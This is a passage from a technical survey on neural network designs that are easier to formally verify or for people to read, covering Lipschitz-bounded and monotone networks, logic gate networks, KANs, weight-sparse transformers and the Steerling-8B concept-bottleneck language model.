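- **A fixed formula** converts unrestricted parameters into an orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions, for example, the parameter can be an angle and the matrix a rotation by that angle. Every angle gives a valid layer.
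- **A modified training algorithm** starts with orthogonal matrices and moves only between them.

Training has to reward large margins as well as a small L, since a module that always returns the same scores has L = 0 and is useless. One common method adds a penalty whenever the margin for the correct class is below √2·L·ε, where ε is the desired distance.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes the largest published networks of this type. They train orthogonal matrices directly and move information across an image by shifting it, without the usual convolutions. The paper also proves that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges can preserve all distances only if it shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. The table below gives the paper's best results at several distances, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. "Certified" means that the label is correct and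 provably stable.

| Image test | Parameters | Distance ε | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

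These distances are small. A change of 36/255 spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image moves each by about two-thirds of one brightness level out of 255. But the results compare well with those of general-purpose verifiers. In the competition's ViT benchmark, every pixel could change by one level, a distance of at most 0.22. The guarantee at 72/255, or 0.28, covers all such changes and holds for more than two-thirds of the CIFAR-10 test images on a network thousands of times larger than the benchmark's transformers.

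The network is less accurate than ordinary classifiers, which have exceeded 80% on ImageNet for years. It reaches 57%, and training for a larger distance reduces this to 41%. An earlier design, AOL, also gives up accuracy to certify more images on CIFAR-10. It certifies 49.0% of images at 108/255, more than LipNeXt does without extra training data, but its ordinary accuracy is only 71.6%.

Attention does not fit this approach. Because of the multiplications described earlier, its sensitivity grows without limit as the inputs grow, much as the slope of x² does. Replacing the product with a squared distance bounds the sensitivity, but the bound grows as the sequence gets longer. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified distances comparable to those of convolutional networks.

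### Monotone modules

A module is monotone in an input if raising that input, while the others stay fixed, never lowers the output. A bank might require its credit-scoring model to be monotone in income, so that an applicant never receives a lower score than an otherwise identical applicant who earns less.

The simplest monotonic module combines nonnegative weights with an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU. Raising an input then never lowers the output of any layer, or of the whole module. Proving this only requires checking the signs of the weights. If the score should fall as an input rises, as it might with existing debt, the designer reverses the sign of that input first. Inputs with no required direction can have first-layer weights of either sign.

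When a module is monotone in all its inputs, its lowest and highest outputs over a box occur at two opposite corners. For example, take

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁)

with both inputs between −1 and 1. The output is 0 at (−1, −1) and 3 at (1, 1), so the exact range is 0 to 3. Two runs are enough, however many neurons are unstable. Interval bounds are also exact here, because without negative weights the upper limit of each sum depends only on upper limits. The hardness results from the previous section do not apply, since the networks that encode logical puzzles need negative weights.

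Monotone modules can represent far fewer functions. The two-neuron module from the previous section equals |x₂| when x₁ is 0, so it falls and then rises, and no monotone module can reproduce it. If a module combines ReLU with non-negative weights, the slope of its output also can never decrease, so it cannot represent a relationship in which each extra dollar of income matters less than the one before. An increasing activation function that levels off avoids this second limitation.

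A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) learns a separate curve for each connection instead of using a fixed activation function, then adds up the results. MonoKAN (Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela, 2024) builds these curves from cubic Hermite splines, which are defined by their height and slope at a series of points. A spline never falls if its heights never fall and each slope is between zero and three times that of the straight lines to the neighbouring points. Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues note in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) that two corner evaluations are enough to find MonoKAN's output range.

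### Networks built from logical theories

Nye (2025), in *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures*, proposes a more ambitious guarantee, in which the structure of a network makes "logical violations mathematically impossible". The construction starts with logical connectives, such as "and", "or" and "not", and the laws they obey. It has three steps:

1. Convert the connectives and laws into a Lawvere theory, an algebraic object in which equivalent expressions are equal.
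2. Assign a small differentiable layer to each connective, and turn each law into an equation that the layers' parameters must satisfy.
3. Connect the layers in the same pattern as the logical formula, and train them without leaving the set of parameters that satisfies the equations.

Nye proves that every network with connective layers and parameters of this kind can be obtained from the construction, apart from differences in how the parameters are written. The proof does not show how closely a practical network obeys the laws.

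For ordinary true-or-false logic, the layers use the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), whose output is always between 0 and 1:

x AND y = σ(β(x + y − 1.5))

x OR y = σ(β(x + y − 0.5))

The number β controls how sharply the output switches. If both inputs are exactly 0 or 1, the error of AND is at most 1/(1 + e^(β/2)), which is about 0.007 when β is 10. The error approaches 0 only as β approaches infinity.

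With other inputs, the laws can fail badly. Nye uses the example of the distributive law, under which "A and (B or C)" equals "(A and B) or (A and C)". If A, B and C are all 0.6 and β is 20, the formulas above give about 0.88 for the left side and almost 0 for the right. As β increases, the two sides approach 1 and 0. An uncertain image classifier could easily output a value like 0.6.

Restricting training to parameters that satisfy the laws does not solve the problem, because sometimes none exist. For instance, "x and x" should equal x, but a sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so no choice of weights can satisfy this law exactly, even for binary inputs.

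Restricting the interface gives a weaker but usable guarantee. When β is 20 and every input is within 0.1 of 0 or 1, each connective's output is within 0.003 of the correct value, so errors do not build up from layer to layer. Layers this sharp are very sensitive to changes in inputs between 0 and 1, and Nye's upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of three of them is about 350.

The networks can compute only functions that the chosen logic can express. Nye presents this limit as a tradeoff for verifiability and reports no experiments. Future work would need to find a way to connect the logic to perception so that an input labelled "pedestrian" is true when a pedestrian is present.

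### Logic gate networks

Designers can obtain exact logic by building a network from logic gates. Each node in a logic gate network takes two bits and outputs one. Two bits have four possible combinations, and a gate assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 16 possible gates. The wiring between nodes is usually random and stays fixed, and training selects the gate for each node.

Training normally works by small adjustments, but a node can't change from one gate to another in small steps. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) describes the usual solution. Formulas that also accept fractions replace the gates. For example, AND becomes ab, NAND ("not both") becomes 1 − ab, and OR becomes a + b − ab. Each node also has 16 trainable numbers, which softmax converts into proportions. The node outputs the average of all 16 formulas' results, weighted by these proportions.

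Suppose a node's proportions are 0.7 for NAND and 0.3 for OR. If both inputs are 1, NAND gives 0 and OR gives 1, so the node outputs 0.3. After training, the engineer "hardens" the network by keeping only the gate with the largest proportion at each node. This node becomes a NAND gate and outputs 0 for the same inputs.

A SAT solver can work on the hardened network directly. If c is the output of a NAND gate with inputs a and b, three clauses describe the gate completely:

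- a or c
- b or c
- not a, or not b, or not c

A NAND gate with inputs a and b and output c can be written for a SAT solver as three clauses, (a ∨ c), (b ∨ c) and (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c). The first two force c to be true if either input is false, and the third forces c to be false if both are true. No two-input gate needs more than four clauses, and the translation is exact. Binarized networks, whose neurons also output single bits, have similar translations. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) notes that SAT solvers also routinely produce proofs that a separate program can check. This is still uncommon among neural network verifiers.

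*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used this translation to check fairness and robustness for all possible inputs. Its networks divide the final gates into one block per class and predict the class whose block outputs the most ones. The confidence of a prediction is the winning block's share of the ones across all blocks.

The fairness check used two encoded copies of a network. A solver searched for two people who differed only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, but received different predictions, the first with confidence above a threshold κ. If no such pair exists, the network is fair above that threshold, though predictions with lower confidence may still be unfair. The robustness check required categorical attributes to match but let each numerical attribute vary slightly.

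The solver also has to compare the number of ones in different blocks. Kresse and colleagues added gates that sort each block, turning 10110 into 11100, for example. After sorting, one block has at least as many ones as another if it has a 1 wherever the other does.

They tested the method on five tabular datasets: German Credit, Law School, COMPAS, and two versions of the Adult income data, one with two income classes and one with five. They trained five networks of each size, all with three layers of 50 to 300 gates. For each network, they ran the solver repeatedly to find the lowest threshold at which the property held, with a limit of eight hours.

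All the fairness searches for gender and ethnicity finished within the time limit, except those for larger German Credit networks. With 150 gates per layer, only one German Credit network finished the gender search in time, and none of the larger ones did. German Credit has the fewest records of the five datasets, at 1,000, but the most attributes, with 16 compared with seven to nine in the others. This is consistent with the earlier point that the number of inputs matters, although Kresse and colleagues call for further study of what determines the running time.

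Each query took less than ten seconds for one of the largest COMPAS networks and one of the smallest German Credit networks. Some robustness results were vacuous, however, because when numerical attributes could vary by four or five steps, the guarantee for the two-class Adult networks began at a confidence level that no possible input reached.

Verification time depended heavily on the size of the final layer, but adding gates to earlier layers had little effect. On the Adult data, the best networks with 150 gates in the final layer were 82.6% accurate, compared with 83.4% for those with 300. A designer could therefore make verification much faster while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy.

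It is harder to say how much faster gate networks are to verify than ordinary ones. Biswas and Rajan earlier studied ordinary networks with similar accuracy on Adult and German Credit, and reported violations and timeouts but no fairness proofs. A direct encoding worked for only one network within three days. However, they tested a stricter property, requiring fairness at every confidence level. Kresse and colleagues omitted a timing comparison with another study because they could not reproduce its running times.

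Researchers had already trained gate networks to recognise images before this study, and Kresse and colleagues left harder image tasks to future work. Later research on larger gate networks has focused on efficiency and the effects of hardening. There appear to be no fairness or robustness proofs of this kind for the larger networks.

Hardening can also reduce accuracy, because it changes the function the network computes. Even when every node strongly favours one gate, the small weights left on other gates can add up. If 100 nodes each put 99% of their weight on "always 0" and 1% on "always 1", and OR gates combine their outputs, the result is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63, before hardening and 0 afterwards.

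Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, proves that a network can be optimal before hardening, with almost all of every node's probability on one gate, and still harden into one that is worse than the best possible gate network by a fixed amount. In experiments on CIFAR-10, the uncertainty in a node's gate choice was a poor predictor of how much hardening that node would increase the error. An estimate based on the training gradients was much more accurate. Gerlach uses this estimate to harden nodes gradually during training, so that the remaining nodes can adapt.

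These losses make a gate network less useful but do not affect the proofs, because Kresse and colleagues verified the hardened networks and measured accuracy on them.

### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

Without MonoKAN's restrictions, the curves in a KAN can rise and fall freely, so the corner method does not work. Verifiers for ReLU networks cannot handle the curves directly either. Schwartz and colleagues replace each curve with a series of straight segments and a limit on the error. A sum of ReLU neurons can reproduce any such series, so the result is a ReLU network with a small, bounded error at each curve. They then use mixed-integer programming to calculate the network's output range.

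More segments reduce the error but make the final problem harder, so the method divides a fixed total among the curves. Suppose two curves both equal z² for z between 0 and 1, but errors in the first affect the output ten times as much. With n equal segments, the largest error in a curve is 1/(4n²). Giving each curve two segments limits the output error to about 0.69, while giving three to the first and one to the second limits it to about 0.53. For a whole network, dividing the segments becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items within a weight limit.

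Schwartz and colleagues compared this method with an equal division of segments on 13 KANs of 20 to 22,200 parameters. With an average of five segments per curve and small input ranges, the method gave a narrower output range for ten networks, the same range for one, and a slightly wider range for two. For the largest network, a weather model, it reduced the width of the output range from 0.715 to 0.511.

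That is still wide for inputs that could vary by only 0.01 in either direction. When the inputs could vary ten times as much, the width rose only to 0.691, which suggests that most of the width came from the approximation. A 14th network, with 53,200 parameters, exceeded the limit of 1,000 seconds per problem for all but the smallest numbers of segments. By contrast, the winner of the 2026 competition solved all but one of the problems on power-grid networks up to 12 times as large, though the properties differed. There is not much evidence so far that KANs take little computation to verify, though they may be easier for people to read.

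The published bounds also fall slightly short of formal verification. The program measured the error of each segment at 1,000 sample points per curve. Schwartz and colleagues derived a correction for the gaps between points but did not implement it, because it was negligible in the cases they examined.

### Training ReLU networks to be easier to verify

A designer can also keep the ordinary ReLU structure and train the network to have fewer unstable neurons.

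In *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) make a network easier to verify by training it to behave similarly inside when an image is slightly altered. For each training image, the algorithm searches for the alteration that changes the network's internal behaviour the most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. It measures this difference by comparing the overall pattern of values in each layer. Counting the neurons that switch on or off would be ideal, but that count changes in jumps, so it can't guide small adjustments.

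They tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using α,β-CROWN with a limit of 120 seconds per image. The table shows results for their largest MNIST network (1.9 million parameters) when each pixel could change by up to 20% of its range. TRADES and Madry are established methods that train on deliberately altered images. ReLU Stable is an earlier method for reducing unstable neurons.

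| Training method | Accuracy | Correct under attack | Stable neurons | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 99.1% | 96.1% | 17.2% | 2.3% |
| Madry | 99.3% | 95.5% | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| ReLU Stable | 99.3% | 96.0% | 4.3% | 1.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | 99.0% | 96.0% | 68.7% | 46.3% |
| ReLU Stable, combined with Liu and colleagues | 98.8% | 95.7% | 78.9% | 88.5% |

All five networks withstood attacks about equally well, so the new method mainly made existing robustness easier to prove. It reduced accuracy by at most half a percentage point. On the two smaller MNIST networks, however, combining it with ReLU Stable or Madry reduced accuracy by about 3 to 6 points.

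The gains also depend on the size of the allowed change. At 10% of the pixel range, the verifier could prove at least 86% of images on the largest network even with the older methods. At 30%, the new method alone kept more than half of the neurons stable, but too many remained unstable for the verifier to finish any proofs in time. When the new method was combined with ReLU Stable, the verifier proved 38.9% of the images.

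## Module types that people can read

A module can be easy for software to check but hard for a person to understand. For example, a solver can prove that a logic gate network treats men and women alike without showing what any single gate stands for. To understand a module, people need parts that each do something recognisable and have few enough connections to trace.

One way to get readable parts is to write them by hand. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues introduced Tracr, a compiler that converts programs in a small language called RASP into transformer weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, point out that these weights are readable because of the compiler rather than anything the network learned. But someone has to write the program first, which rules out tasks that nobody can specify exactly.

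Two newer designs still rely on training but constrain what it can produce. One removes almost all of a transformer's weights so that people can follow the remaining connections. The other inserts a layer of named concepts just before the output.

### Superposition

In an ordinary trained network, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by encoding each concept as a pattern of values across several neurons.

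Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts, A, B and C. The network could use these patterns:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To measure how strongly a concept is present, a later layer multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in the concept's pattern and adds the results. If only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. A ReLU removes the two negative results, so the network recovers all three concepts from two neurons. If A and B are both present, the patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the results for A and B are both 0.5 instead of 1. This error matters little if the two concepts rarely occur together.

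An auditor who looks only at the first neuron cannot tell B from C, and the second neuron does not respond to A. To explain either neuron, the auditor has to know every concept it helps represent.

Researchers can search for these patterns after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) warn that the resulting explanations may reflect the search method as well as the network. They instead tried to discourage superposition during training.

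### Transformers with very few weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has just a few connections, which discourages spreading one concept over many neurons.

Most of the models have eight layers and a design similar to GPT-2. They are trained on Python code generated by larger language models. After every training step, the program keeps the largest entries in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts by keeping all the weights, then keeps fewer and fewer over the first half of training. The models also zero out about three-quarters of the values that pass between operations.

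Keeping fewer nonzero weights makes a model of a given size easier to read but worse at predicting code. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same makes it easier to read and better at predicting code.

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task.

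Their pruning method attaches an on-off switch to every node, where a node is a neuron or a single channel through which a block receives or sends information. It trains the switches to keep task error low with as few nodes as possible. As with logic gates, a smooth approximation makes the switches trainable. A node that is off outputs its average value over the training data, rather than zero, whatever the current input.

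At any given level of error on the tasks, the circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. When Gao and colleagues switched off only the nodes in a circuit, the model became much worse at the task.

### Two circuits step by step

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It relies on an attention head, which computes a query, a key and a value at each position in the text. The head multiplies the query at the current position by the key at each earlier position to get a score. It converts the scores into weights with softmax, then outputs the weighted average of the values. The circuit has two steps:

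1. Near the start of the network, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. Its query at the end of the string is always positive, so it gives a high weight to the opening mark and copies its type. A positive result favours a double closing mark, and a negative result favours a single one.

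Suppose the head considers 20 tokens, and the score is 5 for the opening mark and 0 for the others. The weight of the opening mark is e⁵/(e⁵ + 19), or about 0.89. If the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for everything else, the head outputs 0.89 or −0.89. With 256 tokens, the longest text these models accept, the output would shrink to 0.37 or −0.37 but keep the correct sign.

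This description is a close approximation. When Gao and colleagues replaced the query with a constant, the model's average error on ordinary code rose by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the query, so the variation they ignored accounts for about 18% of the query's effect. The circuit's four main components also have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the task uses only 9 of them, and some of the nodes have additional meanings in other code.

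The second circuit determines whether a Python list is closed with one bracket or two. One attention head gives roughly equal weight to all earlier tokens and averages a signal that marks opening brackets. With k opening brackets among n tokens, the average is proportional to k/n. Another head classifies the list as nested if the average is above a threshold.

This method can misclassify long nested lists. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets among 10 tokens gives 0.2, and a flat list with one gives 0.1, so the circuit classifies both correctly. But if the nested list grows to 20 tokens with no more opening brackets, its result also falls to 0.1, and the circuit classifies it as flat. The string circuit avoids this problem because it depends on a sign, which does not change as the text gets longer.

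Gao and colleagues tested the prediction on the unpruned model, which did fail on long nested lists. They could also make the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists.

These results are audits. The circuit's description led to a counterexample, which disproves the claim that the model closes every nested list correctly. No comparable proof shows that the string circuit works on every input. Only the missing connections are certain for all inputs, because a weight of zero never transmits anything. In a post on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes this certainty as the method's big advantage.

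Reading the circuits also took a lot of work. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three tasks, even though they chose tasks whose circuits looked simple. For the bracket circuit, they merged or removed redundant parts by hand. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the omitted parts have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing which task to look for.

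### The cost of sparse training

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Some of this comes from immature training methods, which leave many neurons permanently inactive. The hardware problem is harder to solve. Gao and colleagues note that an Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its more flexible units, which suit scattered weights better.

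They have not found a way to scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them readable, and they do not expect sparse models to match the most capable dense ones. They hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, a model from 2020, and look for circuits that also occur in larger systems.

A sparse model can also help people study an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its internal values and those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

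In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a dense weight matrix W as the product of two mostly zero matrices, A and B, instead of training a sparse model. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a small unit that takes in a few signals and affects a few others. For the same accuracy, this method used less than 1% of the data that competing methods used, and its circuits had fewer connections.

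This makes large models more accessible, but the results so far are weaker. Yan and colleagues replaced every attention and feed-forward table in GPT-2, but only one in a model with 27 billion parameters. The product AB only approximates the original weights, so a circuit found in it may differ from what those weights do.

### Checking circuits against the full model

Pruning produces a smaller network, which may do a task differently from the original. Drori (2026) examined this in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* by training sparse models on simple stories and pruning them for three language tasks. For two of the tasks, the sparse models' circuits were smaller than a dense model's, as Gao and colleagues had found. For the third, the difference was smaller and appeared in only two of the sparse models.

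Drori then showed that pruning can find circuits the full model does not use. In one test, the circuit had to complete a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The model had no reason to learn this nonsensical task, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, which uses "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

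Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two people always had different genders in the examples used for pruning, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name, which is correct, or by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Only the first rule also works when both people have the same gender.

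The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% in same-gender sentences, so it must have relied mainly on the correct rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random settings, and 77 runs produced a circuit with a low error. Many of these circuits had still learned the wrong rule, and gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero in same-gender sentences.

Some nodes also changed their role. One node distinguished questions from statements in a circuit but not in the full model.

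Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Another important difference from the original experiments is that Drori mostly set inactive nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues used average values. Using zeros gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that averages might have given more faithful ones.

A commenter on Drori's post suggested that pruning can go wrong because, with many nodes to choose from, an algorithm can find some whose removal happens to push the output towards the right answer. The commenter recommended testing a circuit by disturbing nodes outside it, chosen either at random or to make the test harder. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces supposedly irrelevant values with values from other texts.

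The bracket circuit has better support than most, because its description predicted new mistakes that the full model then made. Drori's results are a good reason to distrust a circuit that has only reproduced correct answers on the examples used to find it.

### Explaining single weights

Circuits explain what weights do in one task, but the same weights may have other uses. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether individual nonzero weights have short descriptions that hold across all the text a model normally processes. Each description covers when a weight matters but not what it computes. For example, one weight matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

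Their procedure has three steps:

1. Set one weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change the most.
2. Show these places to a language model, which proposes 100 short Python functions that try to describe what they have in common.
3. Score each function by restoring the weight in only some places, and keep the best one.

The scoring works as follows. Let Δ be the increase in the model's error when the weight is zero everywhere. Let a be the increase that remains after restoring the weight only where the function returns "true", and b the increase that remains after restoring it only where the function returns "false". The score is the smaller of

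1 − a/Δ and b/Δ

A good description makes *a* small and *b* large, because the weight should matter only in the places the description picks out. A description passes if its score is at least 0.75. It must also return "true" in no more than half of all places, since a function that always returned "true" would otherwise get a perfect score.

Suppose Δ is 0.0010, a is 0.0001 and b is 0.0008. The two numbers are 0.9 and 0.8, so the score is 0.8 and the description passes.

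Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then scored each description on ten new text samples. They counted a weight as robustly explained only if its average score was high enough and clearly distinguishable from noise. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed in each model.

| Model | Same text | New text, single check | New text, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
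| Drori's sparse model, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31%, which does not match any column of these results. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, because they have the same architecture and training data. Sparse training raised the robust rate from 1.5% to 9.6%.

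The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the four models always ranked in the same order. Weights with large effects were easier to explain, and about a quarter of those in the sparse models had robust descriptions.

Descriptions of individual weights can be more precise than a label for a whole neuron. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds mainly to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Several of these weights matter for numbers of a particular length, such as one, two or three digits.

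Nobody can yet read every weight in any of these models. In the most readable one, 85% of the nonzero weights have no description that passes the robust test. Some of these weights may have a clear role that the Python functions cannot express, such as detecting whether a phrase refers to a person. The descriptions that do pass are audit results, since they come from samples of text similar to the training data.

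### A language model with named concepts

Concept bottlenecks put the readable part of a network in one place. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the original version for classifiers in 2020. The network first predicts a list of named concepts, and a simple function then predicts the label from those concepts alone. General text involves far more ideas than anyone can list, so a bottleneck for a language model must also carry information that no named concept covers.

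Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs described in August 2026, applies this idea to a model with 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains its design. Steerling is a diffusion language model. It fills in blanks within blocks of 64 tokens, whereas most language models write one token after another.

The main part of Steerling is a transformer, which produces a list of numbers h for each position. Most language models use h directly to calculate a score, called a logit, for every possible token. Steerling first divides it into three parts:

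h = k + u + r

The term k is the sum of the contributions of about 33,000 named concepts, and u is the same sum for about 100,000 unnamed ones. Each concept's contribution is a fixed list of numbers multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1. The residual r is whatever remains. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at each position.

Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it divides into the same parts as h. For example, if the logit for "goal" is 5.0, the concept "football" could contribute 2.7, other named concepts 0.8, unnamed concepts 1.0 and the residual 0.5. Removing the football contribution from h would then lower the logit by exactly 2.7.

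This proof holds for every input but establishes very little. The model calculates r as h − k − u, so the three parts would add up to h even if every concept were meaningless. The division is useful only if the residual is small and the names are accurate, and both have to be measured.

Training penalizes the model when its named concepts do not match the labels of the training text. Other penalties push the unnamed concepts to capture the remaining information without repeating what the named ones contain. Training also randomly drops the residual, so the model cannot depend on it too much.

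By Guide Labs' measure, named and unnamed concepts together account for 88% of the size of the logits, and for 89% after the model learned to follow instructions. In the football example, the figure would be 90%, because the residual is 0.5 out of 5.0. These figures include the unnamed concepts, so the share that people can read is lower.

### What the exact division covers

The division applies only to the last step of the calculation. It shows how much "football" contributed to a token, but not why the transformer activated "football". The concept module contains about 4% of Steerling's parameters, and almost all the rest are in an ordinary dense transformer. Madsen and colleagues state that they do not claim people can understand the whole model.

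One of Guide Labs' experiments shows how separate the two parts can be. The team added a concept's list of numbers to the transformer's earlier layers, which should have made the model write about that concept. In a late version from the main training run, about a third of concepts, mostly less common ones, stayed almost inactive no matter how strong the signal was. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to such signals. After this and other changes, the average score for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 on a scale from 0 to 2.

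The same limit applies to formal verification. Since every activation lies between 0 and 1, a verifier could easily calculate the largest contribution that the named concepts can make to any logit. But the residual has no built-in bound, so to bound the complete logit, the verifier would have to analyse the transformer, which is difficult even for tiny transformers, as the previous sections described.

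### Whether the names are accurate

People could not label enough text by hand, so Guide Labs automated the process. A language model assigned about 500 million short tags to 44 million passages. Software grouped similar tags into concepts, and a language model named each concept. A smaller model then labelled the 11 billion passages in the training data.

To check the names, Guide Labs showed people lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept. The study covered 100 concepts. In 55% of the responses, people said the words formed a recognisable idea, and in 17% they found them incoherent. The rest were borderline.

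In a second test, eight people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts from 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. Names of different but related concepts scored 2.08 or 2.72, depending on how Guide Labs chose them.

This is good evidence that the automatic names are about as good as human ones as labels for the text, but Steerling could still use a concept in a way that does not fit its name. Guide Labs therefore had a language model rate how well each name fits the tokens that the concept makes more likely. The average rating was 3.8 out of 5, so the match is decent but far from perfect.

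A concept can carry information that its name does not mention, a problem called concept leakage. The names are therefore the result of an audit, even though the sum that uses them is exact.

### The effect on performance

Madsen and colleagues argue that the concept module adds little overhead and that this overhead does not grow with scale. They trained smaller models with and without the module across a roughly 1,000-fold range of computing power. Some were diffusion models, and others generated one token at a time.

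Among the diffusion models, ten times as much computing power reduced the best achievable error by about 15% with the module and 12% without it. Among the other models, the reductions were about 15% and 13%. The module makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest models, which puts them at a disadvantage and makes the improvement with size look larger, so the module probably does not make models learn faster.

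A curve fitted to the small models predicted an error of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual error was 2.72, so the error did not suddenly increase at 8 billion parameters. However, the small models leave a lot of uncertainty about larger ones. The 90% range for the error that the curve would eventually approach is about 0.1 to 2.5.

The next table compares Steerling's average benchmark scores with those of other open models. The first column averages seven tests of the base models, and the second averages six tests of the versions trained to follow instructions.

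| Model | Basic model | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Guide Labs describes the basic version as within about 10% of comparable models on average, although those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That is a fair summary of the first column, but Guide Labs' model compares less well in the second, where LLaDA, also a diffusion model, leads by about 10 points before instruction training and 21 points after. All of these competitors came out between 2023 and early 2025, so the gap to the best models of late 2026 is much larger.

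The concept module may not be the main reason for the gap. Guide Labs found that its training data contained too little mathematics and code, and that it had hidden too many tokens late in training, which reduced the model's general knowledge. A further training run with better data and fewer hidden tokens raised the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 14% to 44%. Isolating the module's effect on performance at this size would require training the same 8-billion-parameter model without it.

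## Whether learned functions stay inside the designed boundaries

A designer chooses a module's inputs and where its output goes, but training determines what the module computes. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish structural from semantic decomposition. Structural decomposition divides a network by its architecture, for example into layers or groups of neurons. Semantic decomposition divides it into components that together preserve its behaviour, so that people can reason about each one separately.

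For example, suppose a car should brake if there is a red light or a pedestrian ahead. One module has the label "detects red lights" and outputs a number between 0 and 1. A second module uses only this number to decide whether to brake. If a designer trains the two together, the first module might learn these outputs:

| Situation | Output |
|---|---|
| No red light, no pedestrian | 0.05 |
| No red light, pedestrian | 0.40 |
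| Red light, with or without a pedestrian | 0.95 |

An auditor who counts anything above 0.5 as "red light" will find the module is always right. But the second module can brake whenever the number exceeds 0.2, so the car also stops for pedestrians. The wiring matches the design and the label is accurate, but the output also carries information the label does not cover. If an engineer later installs a better red-light detector, which outputs 0.01 whenever there is no red light, the car will no longer brake for pedestrians.

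### Splitting a trained classifier

Lee and colleagues set two requirements for splitting a trained classifier into one component per class. Each component scores how well an input fits its class, and the highest score determines the prediction.

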